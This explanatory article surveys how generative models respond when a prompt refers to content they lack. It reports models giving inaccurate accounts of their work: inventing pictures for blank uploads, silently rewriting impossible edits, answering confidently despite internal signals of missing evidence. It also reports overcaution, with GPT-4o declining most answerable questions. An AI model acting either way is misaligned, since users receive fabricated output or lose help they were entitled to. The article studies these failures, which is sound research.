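# How generative models should respond when a prompt refers to content they cannot retrieve

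## What it means for a prompt to refer to content a model cannot retrieve

Generative models produce text, images or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. People often describe what they want by referring to something else: a report to summarise, a character to draw, a film to imitate. Usually that content was in the model's training data, the user attached it, or a search engine can find it. Sometimes none of these is true. Suppose someone types "Make a poster in the style of the album Salt Harbour" (a fictitious album) into a system that does not recognise the title. The system can make up a style and draw the poster, ask which album the person means, or reply that it could not find the album.

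The title in that prompt is an unresolved reference, meaning a mention of a work, file, person or object that the model has not received, cannot find or cannot tell apart from others. Such mentions are common in user requests. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 31,537 characters, places, symbols and other visual subjects from user requests to image generators, and 93.1% of them appeared in only one prompt. The team deliberately kept its collection weighted toward rare subjects, so the figure is a rough guide to ordinary requests. Even so, no feasible training set covers all the subjects in a list like that.

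### Why the content is missing

Several quite different faults can lie behind the same poster request, and the repair depends on which one it is.

The simplest case is a missing input. The person writes "here's the sleeve" and attaches a scan, but the upload fails. *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (Gangwar, June 2026) reported that when users asked the chatbots to "restore" a picture but attached nothing, both produced a picture anyway and offered generic apologies when questioned. Models that only describe images do much the same, which Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, named the mirage effect. An input can also go missing partway through a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest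 and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The description of a sleeve that the person gave an hour ago may be gone. Sometimes the wrong file arrives, such as the sleeve of another record. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests this separately from a blank image, which seems right because checking only whether a file is present would not catch the mistake.

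The work may also be real but obscure. Salt Harbour might be a cassette that a band sold at its own concerts in 1991. People own copies, but nobody has put the sleeve online, so neither training nor search can supply it. In other cases a search may find only part of the record, such as a discography page that gives the title, year and track list but no picture. Wang and colleagues distinguish requests that need facts, such as a timeline of Chinese dynasties, from requests that need a visual reference, such as a particular video-game character's costume, which no written description fully specifies. A request for a poster "in the style of" an album mostly needs a visual reference, so the track list is little help.

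If the album came out last Friday, the model has learned nothing about it, because its training data stops at an earlier date, called its cutoff. Wang and colleagues give the example of a generator that, when asked for the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo, returns a polished but invented mascot. Search can help here, unlike with the cassette. But according to *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), the harder part with newly introduced subjects comes after the search, in telling the target apart from similar ones and isolating a clean picture of it.

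When several works share a title, a prompt that uses it could refer to any of them. A folk record, a techno EP and a film soundtrack might all be called Salt Harbour. A model that learned one of them well may draw on it confidently without accounting for the other two. This fault is easy to miss because the output is faithful to a real album, though possibly not the one the user meant.

The album may also not exist. The person may be misremembering "Salt Harvest", or may have copied the title from a chatbot that made it up (a fabricated reference). A model with no record of the title cannot distinguish a nonexistent album from the 1991 cassette.

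Finally, the system may have the work but not the object the prompt refers to. For example, the user may supply the sleeve and ask the system to keep the lighthouse shown on the cover, when the cover shows a pier and no lighthouse. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested eight models that both read and generate images on a wider class of faulty requests, picture edits that the rules of the task made impossible. The models rarely identified the conflict. They planned the edit as if it could work, often describing objects that were not in the picture, or changed the request into one they could complete without saying so.

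### Content the model has but withholds

A person who asks for the full lyrics of a famous song may also get nothing, even though the model has them. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, the assistant declines to reproduce lyrics that are still under copyright and offers to discuss the song's themes instead. It also declines to get round a newspaper's paywall, a borderline case because it probably lacks the article as well. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

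Researchers often file both situations under one word. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on language models that decline to answer, define abstention as any refusal to answer a query. Their scheme has the system's designer score three things, each between 0 and 1:

- a(x), how far the request x can be answered at all;
- c(x, y), the model's confidence in its draft answer y;
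- h(x, y), how well the request and the answer accord with human values such as safety, privacy and fairness.

The refusal score r(x, y) depends on three scores. If any of the three is 0, r is 1 and the system abstains completely. If all three are 1, r is 0 and the system answers. Otherwise, the designer chooses a function M, such as a weighted average or a threshold, to combine the three scores, and the result can be a partial abstention.

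The scheme shows how the two situations differ. The Salt Harbour request lowers a when the title fits several records or the attachment is missing, and lowers c when the model saw little about the album in training. It doesn't affect h, because the poster is harmless. The lyrics request has high a and c, but fails on h if copyright counts among the values. It is clearer to use "abstention" for declining because the model lacks what it needs, and "refusal" for declining because the request is harmful or infringes someone's rights.

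The distinction matters because it determines what the user should do next. A user who is told that the sleeve never arrived can upload it again, while one who is told that the system will not print the lyrics can stop trying. "I can't help with that" doesn't tell either user which problem they have. The two cases overlap, though, because supplying the content sometimes resolves a refusal too. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, the assistant may translate or summarise certain restricted material if the user pastes it in, but may not fetch the same material from a title or a link.

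### How a generator fills the gap

A generator can get information about Salt Harbour from three sources: its training, the user's input and, if the system has one, a search tool. In training, developers adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs resemble the examples they show it. The model keeps mostly general patterns from these examples, plus the particulars of works that appeared often. The user's input includes the prompt, the earlier conversation and any attached files. *Gen-Searcher*, a study from March 2026, found that few image generators had a search tool at the time. It names Google's Nano Banana Pro as one of a handful of advanced commercial models that searched before drawing, but these looked up only text. By October, *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* listed a number of research systems that fetched both text and pictures.

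When none of the three supplies the content, the model still produces output. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text, and there is always one to choose. Most image generators start from random noise and refine it in steps towards a picture that fits the prompt, and some picture always fits. The words "poster", "album", "salt" and "harbour" are all familiar, so the result might be a weathered pier in faded blue with handsome lettering. It will look as finished as a poster based on the real sleeve because the model was trained on a great many posters, but a likeness to the sleeve would require training on this particular album.

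Wang and colleagues' benchmark scores how accurately a picture shows its subject separately from how well the picture is made. For accuracy, it checks details such as whether a celebrity is recognisable or a hoe has the traditional shape. On prompts that depend on specific knowledge, the leading open generators scored 21 to 28 out of 100 overall, at most half of what the best commercial systems scored.

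They attribute the behaviour to developers training image generators to always produce an image, which leaves a generator no way to signal that it lacks the knowledge. An image generator on its own outputs only pixels, so any question to the user about Salt Harbour has to come from the language model that many products place in front of the generator to read and prepare the request.

That language model can also make things worse. It is often set up to expand a short prompt into a long one and pass the result straight to the generator. If the expansion includes "the muted maritime palette of Salt Harbour", the generator receives a guess as an instruction. The open generators that Wang and colleagues tested treated everything they received as authoritative, so they could not discount such a guess.

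### The possible responses

A stand-in is content that the model makes up in place of what the user referred to. For the poster, the system draws a pier, puts SALT HARBOUR across the top and returns the picture without comment. Someone who owns the record will see at once that the picture is wrong, but someone who is organising a friend's birthday and has never seen the sleeve may well print it.

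A clarifying question tries to settle which work, or what kind of output, the user wants, such as "Which Salt Harbour do you mean? The artist's name would help, or a photo of the cover." The artist's name may be enough when works share a title, but only the photo helps with the 1991 cassette. A question that asks for the name alone can therefore use up one of the user's turns without helping the system identify the work.

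In a not-found reply, the system draws nothing and reports that the model does not have the content or could not find it. An example is "I don't recognise an album called Salt Harbour, and a web search found nothing under that title."

In practice, a system can combine these responses. It might draw the pier and write, "I couldn't find Salt Harbour, so I guessed this style from the title alone. If you send me the cover, I'll redo it." This reply offers a labelled stand-in, meaning one openly presented as invented or approximate, and then requests the missing cover. Wen and colleagues would call this a partial abstention. It also fits a general rule in the 2025 *Model Spec* that an assistant that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the remaining ones. Here, the system can still make a poster even though it cannot match the style of Salt Harbour. Under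 the 2026 version, by Mowshowitz's account, the model should cover the likely readings of an ambiguous request where it can and seek clarification as needed. If two records share the title, that could mean making two rough posters, one for the folk record and one for the techno EP, and asking which to finish.

A labelled stand-in can use the same picture as an unlabelled one and differ only in the accompanying sentence, which has to be accurate. "Inspired by Salt Harbour" would be misleading because it implies that the system had seen the album. An unlabelled stand-in is not a mild form of abstention. Wen and colleagues exclude ignoring or reframing the question from their definition of abstention and class both as failures to follow instructions. It is harder to decide which honest response serves the user best, which depends partly on how much trouble a wrong picture would cause compared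 with the bother of answering a question.

### "I could not find it" and "it does not exist"

A not-found reply describes the result of a search, while "There is no album called Salt Harbour" is a claim about the world. A failed search supports that claim only to the extent that the search would have found the album if it existed.

Some invented figures show how weak that support can be. Suppose 90 of every 100 album titles people type are real, and the system's search finds 70% of real albums and never returns a false match. It will find 63 of the real albums and miss 27. It will also find nothing for the 10 titles that do not exist, so 27 of the 37 failed searches, nearly three in four, will concern real albums. A system that answered each failed search with "no such album" would be wrong most of the time, including to people who own the album or made it. If the search found 99% of real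 albums, the same answer would be wrong only about once in twelve. Search is likely to be weakest for self-released cassettes, which are also the works most likely to prompt the question.

The stronger claim is sometimes fair. When the user has supplied the sleeve, the model can check all of it, and "there is no lighthouse on this cover" is a reasonable statement if the model reads images well. Question sets about documents work in a similar way. In QASPER, as Wen and colleagues describe it, experts mark a question unanswerable when the text provided contains no answer. That judgement applies only to the text, and an answer may exist elsewhere. To deny that an album exists, a model would need comparable evidence, such as a complete discography from the band that the user named.

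"I could not find it" can also be false, because it implies that the system searched. A model that has no search tool, or did not use the one it had, can truthfully say only that it does not recognise the title.

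## Recognising that the referenced content is missing

A system can request the sleeve of Salt Harbour, or report that it could not find one, only if some part of the system detects that the sleeve is missing. Before the model starts, ordinary software can run the checks that need the least computation. Other checks examine the model's internal state as it processes the prompt, and those that need the most computation generate several answers and compare them.

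### Checks outside the model

The software that passes a request to the model has a list of the files sent with that request. If the prompt reads "here's the sleeve" and the list is empty, the upload failed, and a program can detect this by counting the files. Deciding whether the prompt refers to an attachment at all is less certain. A search for words like "attached" will miss "make it look more like this cover" and wrongly flag someone who mentions a poster attached to their wall. A small language model could classify the wording instead, though this would take slightly more computation.

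The same software can open each file and catch an empty document or a picture that is all one colour. It also has a record of anything it cut from a long conversation. Search tools and web browsers usually report a failure with an error code, but many websites return a login form or a "page not found" message with a code that means success, so a program should also check the page's text. These checks don't detect a valid file that is the wrong one, such as a photo of the sleeve of a different record from the one the prompt mentions.

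Once the software has found a gap, it should add a note about it to the prompt. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of it removed, and asked for the missing parts. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100 on F1, a score that combines how many of the missing parts a model found with how many of its answers were right. Three models were also tested on the reverse task, finding foreign lines inserted into poems, and they found nearly all of them. Putting a marker at each gap raised these models' scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. The models are now old, and a failed upload is a different case because the model has no complete version to compare. Even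 so, adding "the user attached no file" to the prompt takes almost no effort.

### Whether the model recognises a name

When a prompt gives only a title, there is no file to count, but the model's internal state may still show whether the title is familiar. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them through a series of layers. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correlate with a particular property of the text.

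Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the names in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature received a score for detecting unknown names:

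s = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f(unknown) is the share of unknown names on which the feature is active, and f(known) is the same share for known names. A perfect detector would score 1. The team picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, so that it would work for songs as well as players. This feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and on a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart for known names was active on the real titles. The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as an album released last Friday would be.

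The features affect whether the model answers. When the team strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Features that represent being unable to answer are active from the start of a conversation, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan's suppresses them. They can be wrongly suppressed when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and credited that person with a paper by other authors. If Salt Harbour were an obscure cassette by a famous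 band, the band's name could suppress these features in the same way, and the model would describe a sleeve it has no information about.

The team left such half-familiar names out of the Gemma experiments, so we can learn little about them from the results. A detector for them would have to respond to the question as well as the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the reply, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A system relying on this feature would miss many invented answers or interrupt many good ones.

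Entirely unfamiliar names are easier to detect. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) used Pythia, an older family of models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it. Real names had a median of 112 to 1,989 appearances, depending on the kind of fact, and invented names had between 0 and 2. The team then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to distinguish real names from invented ones. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in models with more than two billion parameters. If the probe flags a title as unfamiliar, that supports only the response "I don't recognise this title", because the probe would presumably also flag a real but obscure cassette.

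A person who is unsure about the cyclist Allan Peiper can give a safer, more general description, such as "a cyclist". The Pythia models overwhelmingly preferred specific completions, even for names absent from their training data and when a correct general completion was available. This is not very surprising, because Pythia was not trained as an assistant, but it shows that a model can have a usable signal of unfamiliarity without acting on it.

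### Whether the material contains the answer

A search may find the right album but return a page with only a track list. The system then has to judge whether what it retrieved answers the request. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in three language models of the time. They paired questions with passages, some of which lacked the answer, and trained a probe on the activations at the first word of the reply. The probe readily separated answerable from unanswerable questions, including unanswerable ones for which the model went on to invent an answer.

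They also found that models were much better at spotting unanswerable questions when the prompt told them what to do if the passage lacked the answer. On a set of real Google queries, this instruction raised one model's F1 for spotting such questions from 5.7 to 85.6. It also lowered scores on answerable questions by about 8% on average.

A probe can learn patterns specific to one set of questions and fail on another. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tried a simpler method on two newer models. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, v. The score for a new question is h · v, where h is its activations. A higher score means the question looks more like the unanswerable examples.

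On questions from the same dataset, the direction caught 82% to 84% of unanswerable cases on average, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On new datasets, the catch rate fell by 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction. When Lavi and colleagues reviewed cases the method got wrong, they found that 26% were mislabelled in the dataset, so the true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

Even good detectors raise many false alarms when gaps are rare. Suppose 5 in every 100 requests refer to missing content, and a probe catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. Per 100 requests, it will flag 4 real gaps and about 14 requests with nothing missing. A flag is therefore a good reason to run a search or a second check before telling the user that the content is missing.

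### Do models "know" that something is missing?

Researchers often describe such findings by saying that the model knows and fails to say so. For visual material, the fullest evidence comes from Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*. They built 1,404 pairs of test items from simulated physics videos. In one item of each pair the outcome can be determined. In the other a wall hides the decisive moment, the video stops too early, or the question itself is faulty, for example because it asks about a ball that isn't there. Their score rewards a model only if it can tell the two apart:

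PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable items − abstention on answerable items)

A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.292, the highest of the 16 models. Models noticed faulty questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence, which is a problem for requests that depend on a picture.

Yet probes on an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, separated the two kinds of item with an AUROC of up to 0.91, even when tested on a different kind of scene or fault from the one they were trained on. The weakest transfer reached only 0.57, and Pramono and colleagues chose the best layer after seeing the test results, which slightly inflates the scores. Stronger evidence came from keeping only the unanswerable videos for which the model had confidently made up an answer. Average accuracy barely changed, so the information was present in the model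 even when its output did not reflect it.

With a low reasoning setting, explicitly instructing Gemini 3.1 Pro to write "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised its abstention rate on unanswerable items from 30% to 86%. The rate on answerable items rose only from about 1.5% to 4.9%, so the model was not simply abstaining more often regardless of the evidence.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, offer a partial explanation, based on mathematics and code, of why a model would need to be told to report missing content. They gave 11 language models problems with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined but which a model may report as 0. A single direction in the activations separated impossible problems from sound ones with an average AUROC of 0.939. They then compared this direction with the one that drives refusals of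 harmful requests, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average cosine was 0.087, or an angle of about 85 degrees. The angle was already wide in models that had not yet had instruction training.

This suggests that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests will not by itself teach it to admit that it lacks something. But models may also abstain through routes that Du and Hu did not measure, and impossible arithmetic is quite different from a missing album sleeve. In their closest test, which used passages that lacked the answer, pushing the activations along the corresponding direction changed behaviour by only 4 to 24 percentage points more than a random push did, compared with 33 to 44 points for mathematics and code in the most responsive model.

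*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) presents the most careful challenge to the idea that models "know" when a question is unanswerable. Probes on five models scored 0.97 to 0.99 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions in a popular dataset. But a classifier that only counted the words in each question, without access to any model, scored 0.87. The unanswerable questions were often philosophical and used different vocabulary, so the probes may have largely detected the topic.

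Wagner then tested real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Word counts did little better than chance (0.59), and the probes' scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.78. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best. When Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to challenge false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the faulty questions and 57% of the sound ones. When a probe decided which questions got the instruction, the model objected to 42% of the faulty questions and 14% of the sound ones.

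The claim is fair when the gap is obvious, such as a wall blocking a video or a name unfamiliar to the model. It is overstated when a plausible request contains a mistaken detail, because there is only a weak internal signal in that case. Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the experiments that examined models' internals used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so how the largest commercial models behave is unclear. None of the experiments examined an image generator. In a product that puts a language model in front of the generator, the probe would have to go in the language model.

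### Comparing several answers

People who use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot read its activations, so they have to work from its output. The simplest sign in the output that content is missing is the probability the model assigned to its own words. In one of Wagner's tests, on Gemma 2 2B, this probability separated questions about made-up countries from questions about prominent real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. On the Reddit questions it was close to useless, at 0.49 to 0.58, because the models answered faulty questions as fluently as sound ones.

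Another option is to run the same prompt several times with some randomness and see whether the answers agree. A program can group the answers by meaning and calculate their semantic entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten runs name ten different bands as the makers of Salt Harbour, each share is 0.1 and H is about 2.3. If all ten name the same band, H is 0. Wide disagreement is a good reason to suspect guessing.

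Agreement between samples is much weaker evidence that the model has the content, because a suggestive title can lead it to make the same guess every time. The words "salt" and "harbour" suggest the sea so strongly that ten descriptions of the sleeve might all include a pier in faded blue. Asking about something the title gives no clue to, such as the fourth track, probably helps, because the guesses are more likely to differ. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, so the poor results for single-answer confidence only suggest that semantic entropy might also do poorly on false assumptions.

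Slobodkin and colleagues had the model keep several likely replies instead of only the top one. They found that a lower-ranked reply often acknowledged that the question was unanswerable even when the top reply did not. A system could treat that lower-ranked reply as a sign that the question may be unanswerable.

Disagreement between images is harder to interpret. Even two drawings of a famous record sleeve will differ, because each starts from different noise. It is more useful to compare details that the real sleeve fixes, such as the number of figures on it, than to compare whole images.

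The input-removal check has the system answer twice, once with the supposed input and once without it. If the system describes the input the same way both times, the description did not come from the input. The check therefore works even when the system repeats the same invention. It catches the mirage effect, in which a system describes an input it never received, and also detects when a file arrived but had no influence on the answer. The check roughly doubles the computation for each request. A system that uses random sampling needs more, because it takes several runs of each kind to tell a real change from chance.

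Comparing a model's answers with and without an input gives false alarms when the rest of the prompt already contains the same information. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld one of two inputs from ten models that read text and images, then restored it. Restoring the input changed the answer in a median of 70.1% of cases when the task was to name a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, but in 7.4% when the inputs were a formula and a graph of the same function. These rates don't measure how well the check detects missing content, but they show that an unchanged answer is suspicious only if the input should have added something.

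Asking the model whether the missing input matters would take less work. Javadov and colleagues tried this, and the median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% on every task. Models rarely reported insufficient evidence, but they were often right when they did. The prompts mostly didn't mention the withheld input, and they told the models that repeating the same answer was acceptable. When the team removed that reassurance and retested two models, the median predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. A prompt that says "here's the sleeve" gives the model a stronger clue that something is missing, so the results for a failed upload could be better.

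Input removal is not very useful when the prompt supplies only a title. Removing "Salt Harbour" from the request will change the poster whether or not the model has encountered the album, because the words themselves affect the picture.

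## Searching for the work before responding

A system that does not recognise the title Salt Harbour can look it up. Judging whether the results show the right work is a separate problem from knowing the work beforehand, because a search engine nearly always returns something. A search for "Salt Harbour album cover" might bring up the techno EP, a seaside hotel and a stock photo of a pier, even if the user meant the folk record.

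*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered how often the models abstained on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Models did worst on questions that lacked context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. They abstained on 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it. A title shared by several albums poses the same problem, because a search can find a good answer about one album and give the model no reason to consider the others.

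### How an image agent finds a reference

An image agent is a language model, usually one that can also read images, that runs searches, then gives an image generator a rewritten prompt and some reference images. The agent in *Qwen-Image-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first lists the questions that the prompt leaves open, then sends each one to reasoning, web search or image search. For the poster, the open questions might include who made the album, which a text search can answer, and what the sleeve looks like, which requires a picture.

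*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* recommends searching for text first, even when the goal is a picture. A bare title makes a poor image query and gives the agent nothing to check the results against. Text can also correct a basic misunderstanding. *TextTIGER* (Ozaki, Jinnno and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Giant's Castle", a mountain in South Africa that a generator could easily draw as a castle. For Salt Harbour, a review might supply the band's name and the year, and mention a red boat on the cover. The agent can then add the name and year to its image search and reject any cover without a boat.

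The agent then compares each remaining picture, along with its caption and source page, with the facts from the text search. It also compares the pictures with one another, because a mix-up is less likely if several sites show the same sleeve. Online shops often copy each other's images, though, so five matching thumbnails may come from one source. If no picture matches the facts, or two different sleeves match equally well, the agent goes back to the text for more detail. Qwen-Image-Agent ranks the candidates and keeps the most relevant. Ranking alone is risky when the sleeve is not online, because some candidate will still rank first.

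A photo of the correct record sleeve may also show a shop shelf, and generators tend to reproduce everything in a reference image. So the agent crops the photo to the sleeve before passing it to the generator.

Retrieved text also needs to be shortened. Ozaki and colleagues tested this on landmarks by scoring how closely each generated image resembled a real photo. The generator Qwen-Image scored 40.4 with only a caption. Its score fell to 20.2 when the team added the introductions of the relevant Wikipedia articles, but rose to between 52 and 55 when a language model first summarised them to a suitable length. The full introductions did help two of the five generators on this measure, but less than the summaries did.

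### How often agents find the right image

*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* tested agents on Savanna, a set of 500 prompts about things that first appeared in the news in July 2026, including football kits, film posters, cars and album covers. To imitate the web as it looks just after an announcement, the team limited its searches to results published within three days of each news story. For each target it retrieved eight images and had a model judge which ones showed the right thing. It then calculated the retrieval confusion:

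κ(u) = 1 − |I_u ∩ I_e| / |I_u|

Here I_u is the set of images that the query u returned, and I_e is the set of images that show the target e. If six of the eight returned images show something else, κ is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The team kept only queries with a κ of at least 0.5. A query about a T-shirt that the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the 2026 World Cup scored 0.25, so the team excluded it as too easy. They kept a query about a face-shaped bag in the same photos, which scored 0.75.

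An agent's search score is the percentage of prompts for which its references show the right target clearly enough to draw from. The generation score rates the finished picture:

100 × (0.8 × identity + 0.2 × context)

Identity is 1 if the picture shows the target correctly, 0.2 if it does so partly, and 0 if it doesn't show the target at all. Context is the share of the other requested details, such as the setting, that the picture shows correctly. An AI judge assigned the scores. In a check of 100 images, it agreed with people on 98% of the search and identity judgements.

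The results below all use Google's Nano Banana Pro as the generator, so they differ only in how the system searched.

| Search by | Search score | Generation score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro itself | not scored | 26.1 |
| *Gen-Searcher* | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| SCOPE, an agent framework, with GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| Ranger-8B | 67.2 | 58.9 |

SCOPE, running on one of OpenAI's strongest models, had the best search score of the earlier systems but found a usable reference for only about half the prompts. The Savanna team trained Ranger-8B, a much smaller model, on 15,119 worked examples of the text-first method. With Ranger-8B's references, Nano Banana Pro scored more than twice as high as with its own search. *Gen-Searcher* reported that Nano Banana Pro's built-in search looks up only text, which probably explains part of the difference.

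The individual steps also seem to help. Ranger's first image search put a correct picture among the top four results for 71.7% of prompts, compared with 66.0% when GPT-5.1 wrote a query straight from the prompt. The small model Ranger is built on reached 54.4% without a text search, but it also lacked Ranger's training, so the text search may not account for the whole gap. On the most confusing prompts, Ranger's search score was 56.4, compared with about 40 for the two strongest rivals. Cropping raised the identity score by 3.8 points with Nano Banana Pro and 6.3 points with a weaker generator.

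Savanna suits Ranger because the team used the same software to produce Ranger's training prompts from earlier news. Savanna also can't show whether an agent gives up when it should, since every prompt has a findable answer. The team discarded queries when none of the retrieved images showed the target or when the images matched two or more possible targets. An agent that returns no reference gets the same score as one that returns the wrong cover, so there is no penalty for guessing. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can find last week's album cover, but little evidence of how it would respond to the 1991 cassette.

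### What to learn and what to look up

Developers could avoid some searches by teaching the generator more, but *Gen-Searcher* trained only the search agent and left the generator unchanged. Its benchmark, KnowGen, has 630 prompts that need outside knowledge and mostly scores whether the subject looks right and any writing in the picture is correct. The open generator Qwen-Image scored 14.98 alone, 22.91 with an untrained agent following a written search procedure, and 31.52 with the trained agent. Without further training, the same agent raised Nano Banana Pro from 50.38 to 53.30. Almost all of that gain came from how the subject looked, which fits with Nano Banana Pro already searching for text.

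Wang and colleagues trained the generator as well as the agent. They argue that a generator can learn things that are stable and common enough, such as the design of a flag or the look of a famous character, while rare or recent things have to come from search. They count a piece of knowledge k as learned by a generator G if looking it up makes little difference:

E[Q(G, p, search for k) − Q(G, p, no search)] < ε

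Q is the quality of the picture on a scale from 0 to 1, E is the average over prompts p that need k, and ε is a small tolerance. The line between what a generator should learn and what it should look up therefore depends on the generator, and changes when developers retrain it.

Deciding when to search matters because unnecessary searching does harm. On 100 prompts that generators already handled well, an agent that looked up everything the generator might not know lowered Qwen-Image-2's score from 70.7 to 60.4 out of 100. Sometimes the generator followed a retrieved picture over something it already had right, and sometimes it copied the picture's background and layout. On prompts that needed a visual reference, the same approach raised the score from 37.2 to 45.3.

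Wang and colleagues' own agent makes at most three search queries, and only for gaps it rates as critical or important. It picks references that add little beyond the missing detail, and its prompt specifies what the generator should take from each. The team first paired this agent with a small generator, which scored 26.4 on prompts that needed outside knowledge. They then trained the generator to favour the best of its own search-assisted pictures over the worst, which raised the score to 29.2. Retraining the agent to search only where the improved generator still needed help raised it to 31.8. Without search, the improved generator scored 25.0, so it still needed search after the extra training. All of these scores are far below GPT-Image-2's 71.0, which the team attributes to the small size of their generator.

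The two studies seem to disagree about whether a search agent works equally well with any generator. *Gen-Searcher*'s agent transferred easily, but Wang and colleagues' retraining added 2.6 points with the generator it was tuned for and only 0.4 with the original generator. One likely reason is that every KnowGen prompt needs a search, so *Gen-Searcher*'s agent never had to decide not to search. The original generator may also have been worse at using references.

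The agent should clearly look up Salt Harbour, because no sensible training plan would include an obscure cassette. Shared titles are harder, because the agent might see no reason to search if the generator already knows the folk record well. The harm that Wang and colleagues found came from retrieved material reaching the generator, so a quick text search for other works with the same title should be safe if only the agent sees the results.

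### Whether the retrieved text contains the answer

When someone wants a summary or a description, the agent has to judge whether the pages it found contain what the person asked for. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested this in more than 30 language models. They took questions that models could answer from supplied passages and altered the question or the passage in one of 176 ways. The alterations produced six kinds of problem:

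- information missing from the passage;
- wording with more than one meaning;
- facts that contradict each other;
- a question that rests on a false assumption;
- information at the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question is about a city's average income;
- a request for an opinion when the passage gives only facts.

Some alterations were mild enough that the model should still have answered. In the rest, it had to abstain and give the right reason. On single passages, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did this in 73.0% of cases. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. A web search usually returns several documents, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its result by less than one percentage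 point.

A model can also be too cautious. On single passages, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Across models, those that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other.

Models recognised missing information more easily than any other problem, but they also overused it as a reason for not answering. They gave it in a quarter of all their responses on single passages, often when the question was ambiguous or the information was at the wrong level of detail. If a search for Salt Harbour found three albums with that title, a reply that the information is missing might lead the user to photograph the sleeve when the artist's name would have been enough. *RefusalBench* already gave the models a list of reasons to choose from, so a list alone doesn't solve the problem.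 Requiring the model to quote the passages behind its choice might help, because quotes about two different artists would reveal the ambiguity.

Models are much better at abstaining when a page states outright that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that six models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence they retrieved indicated that there was no answer. When all of it seemed to support an answer, they abstained on only 16% to 20%. But only 13% to 22% of the documents the searches returned indicated that a question was unanswerable. Such documents are probably even rarer for albums, since people rarely publish pages saying that a record such as Salt Harbour doesn't exist. The system usually has to infer that from a series of unhelpful results.

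### When to stop searching

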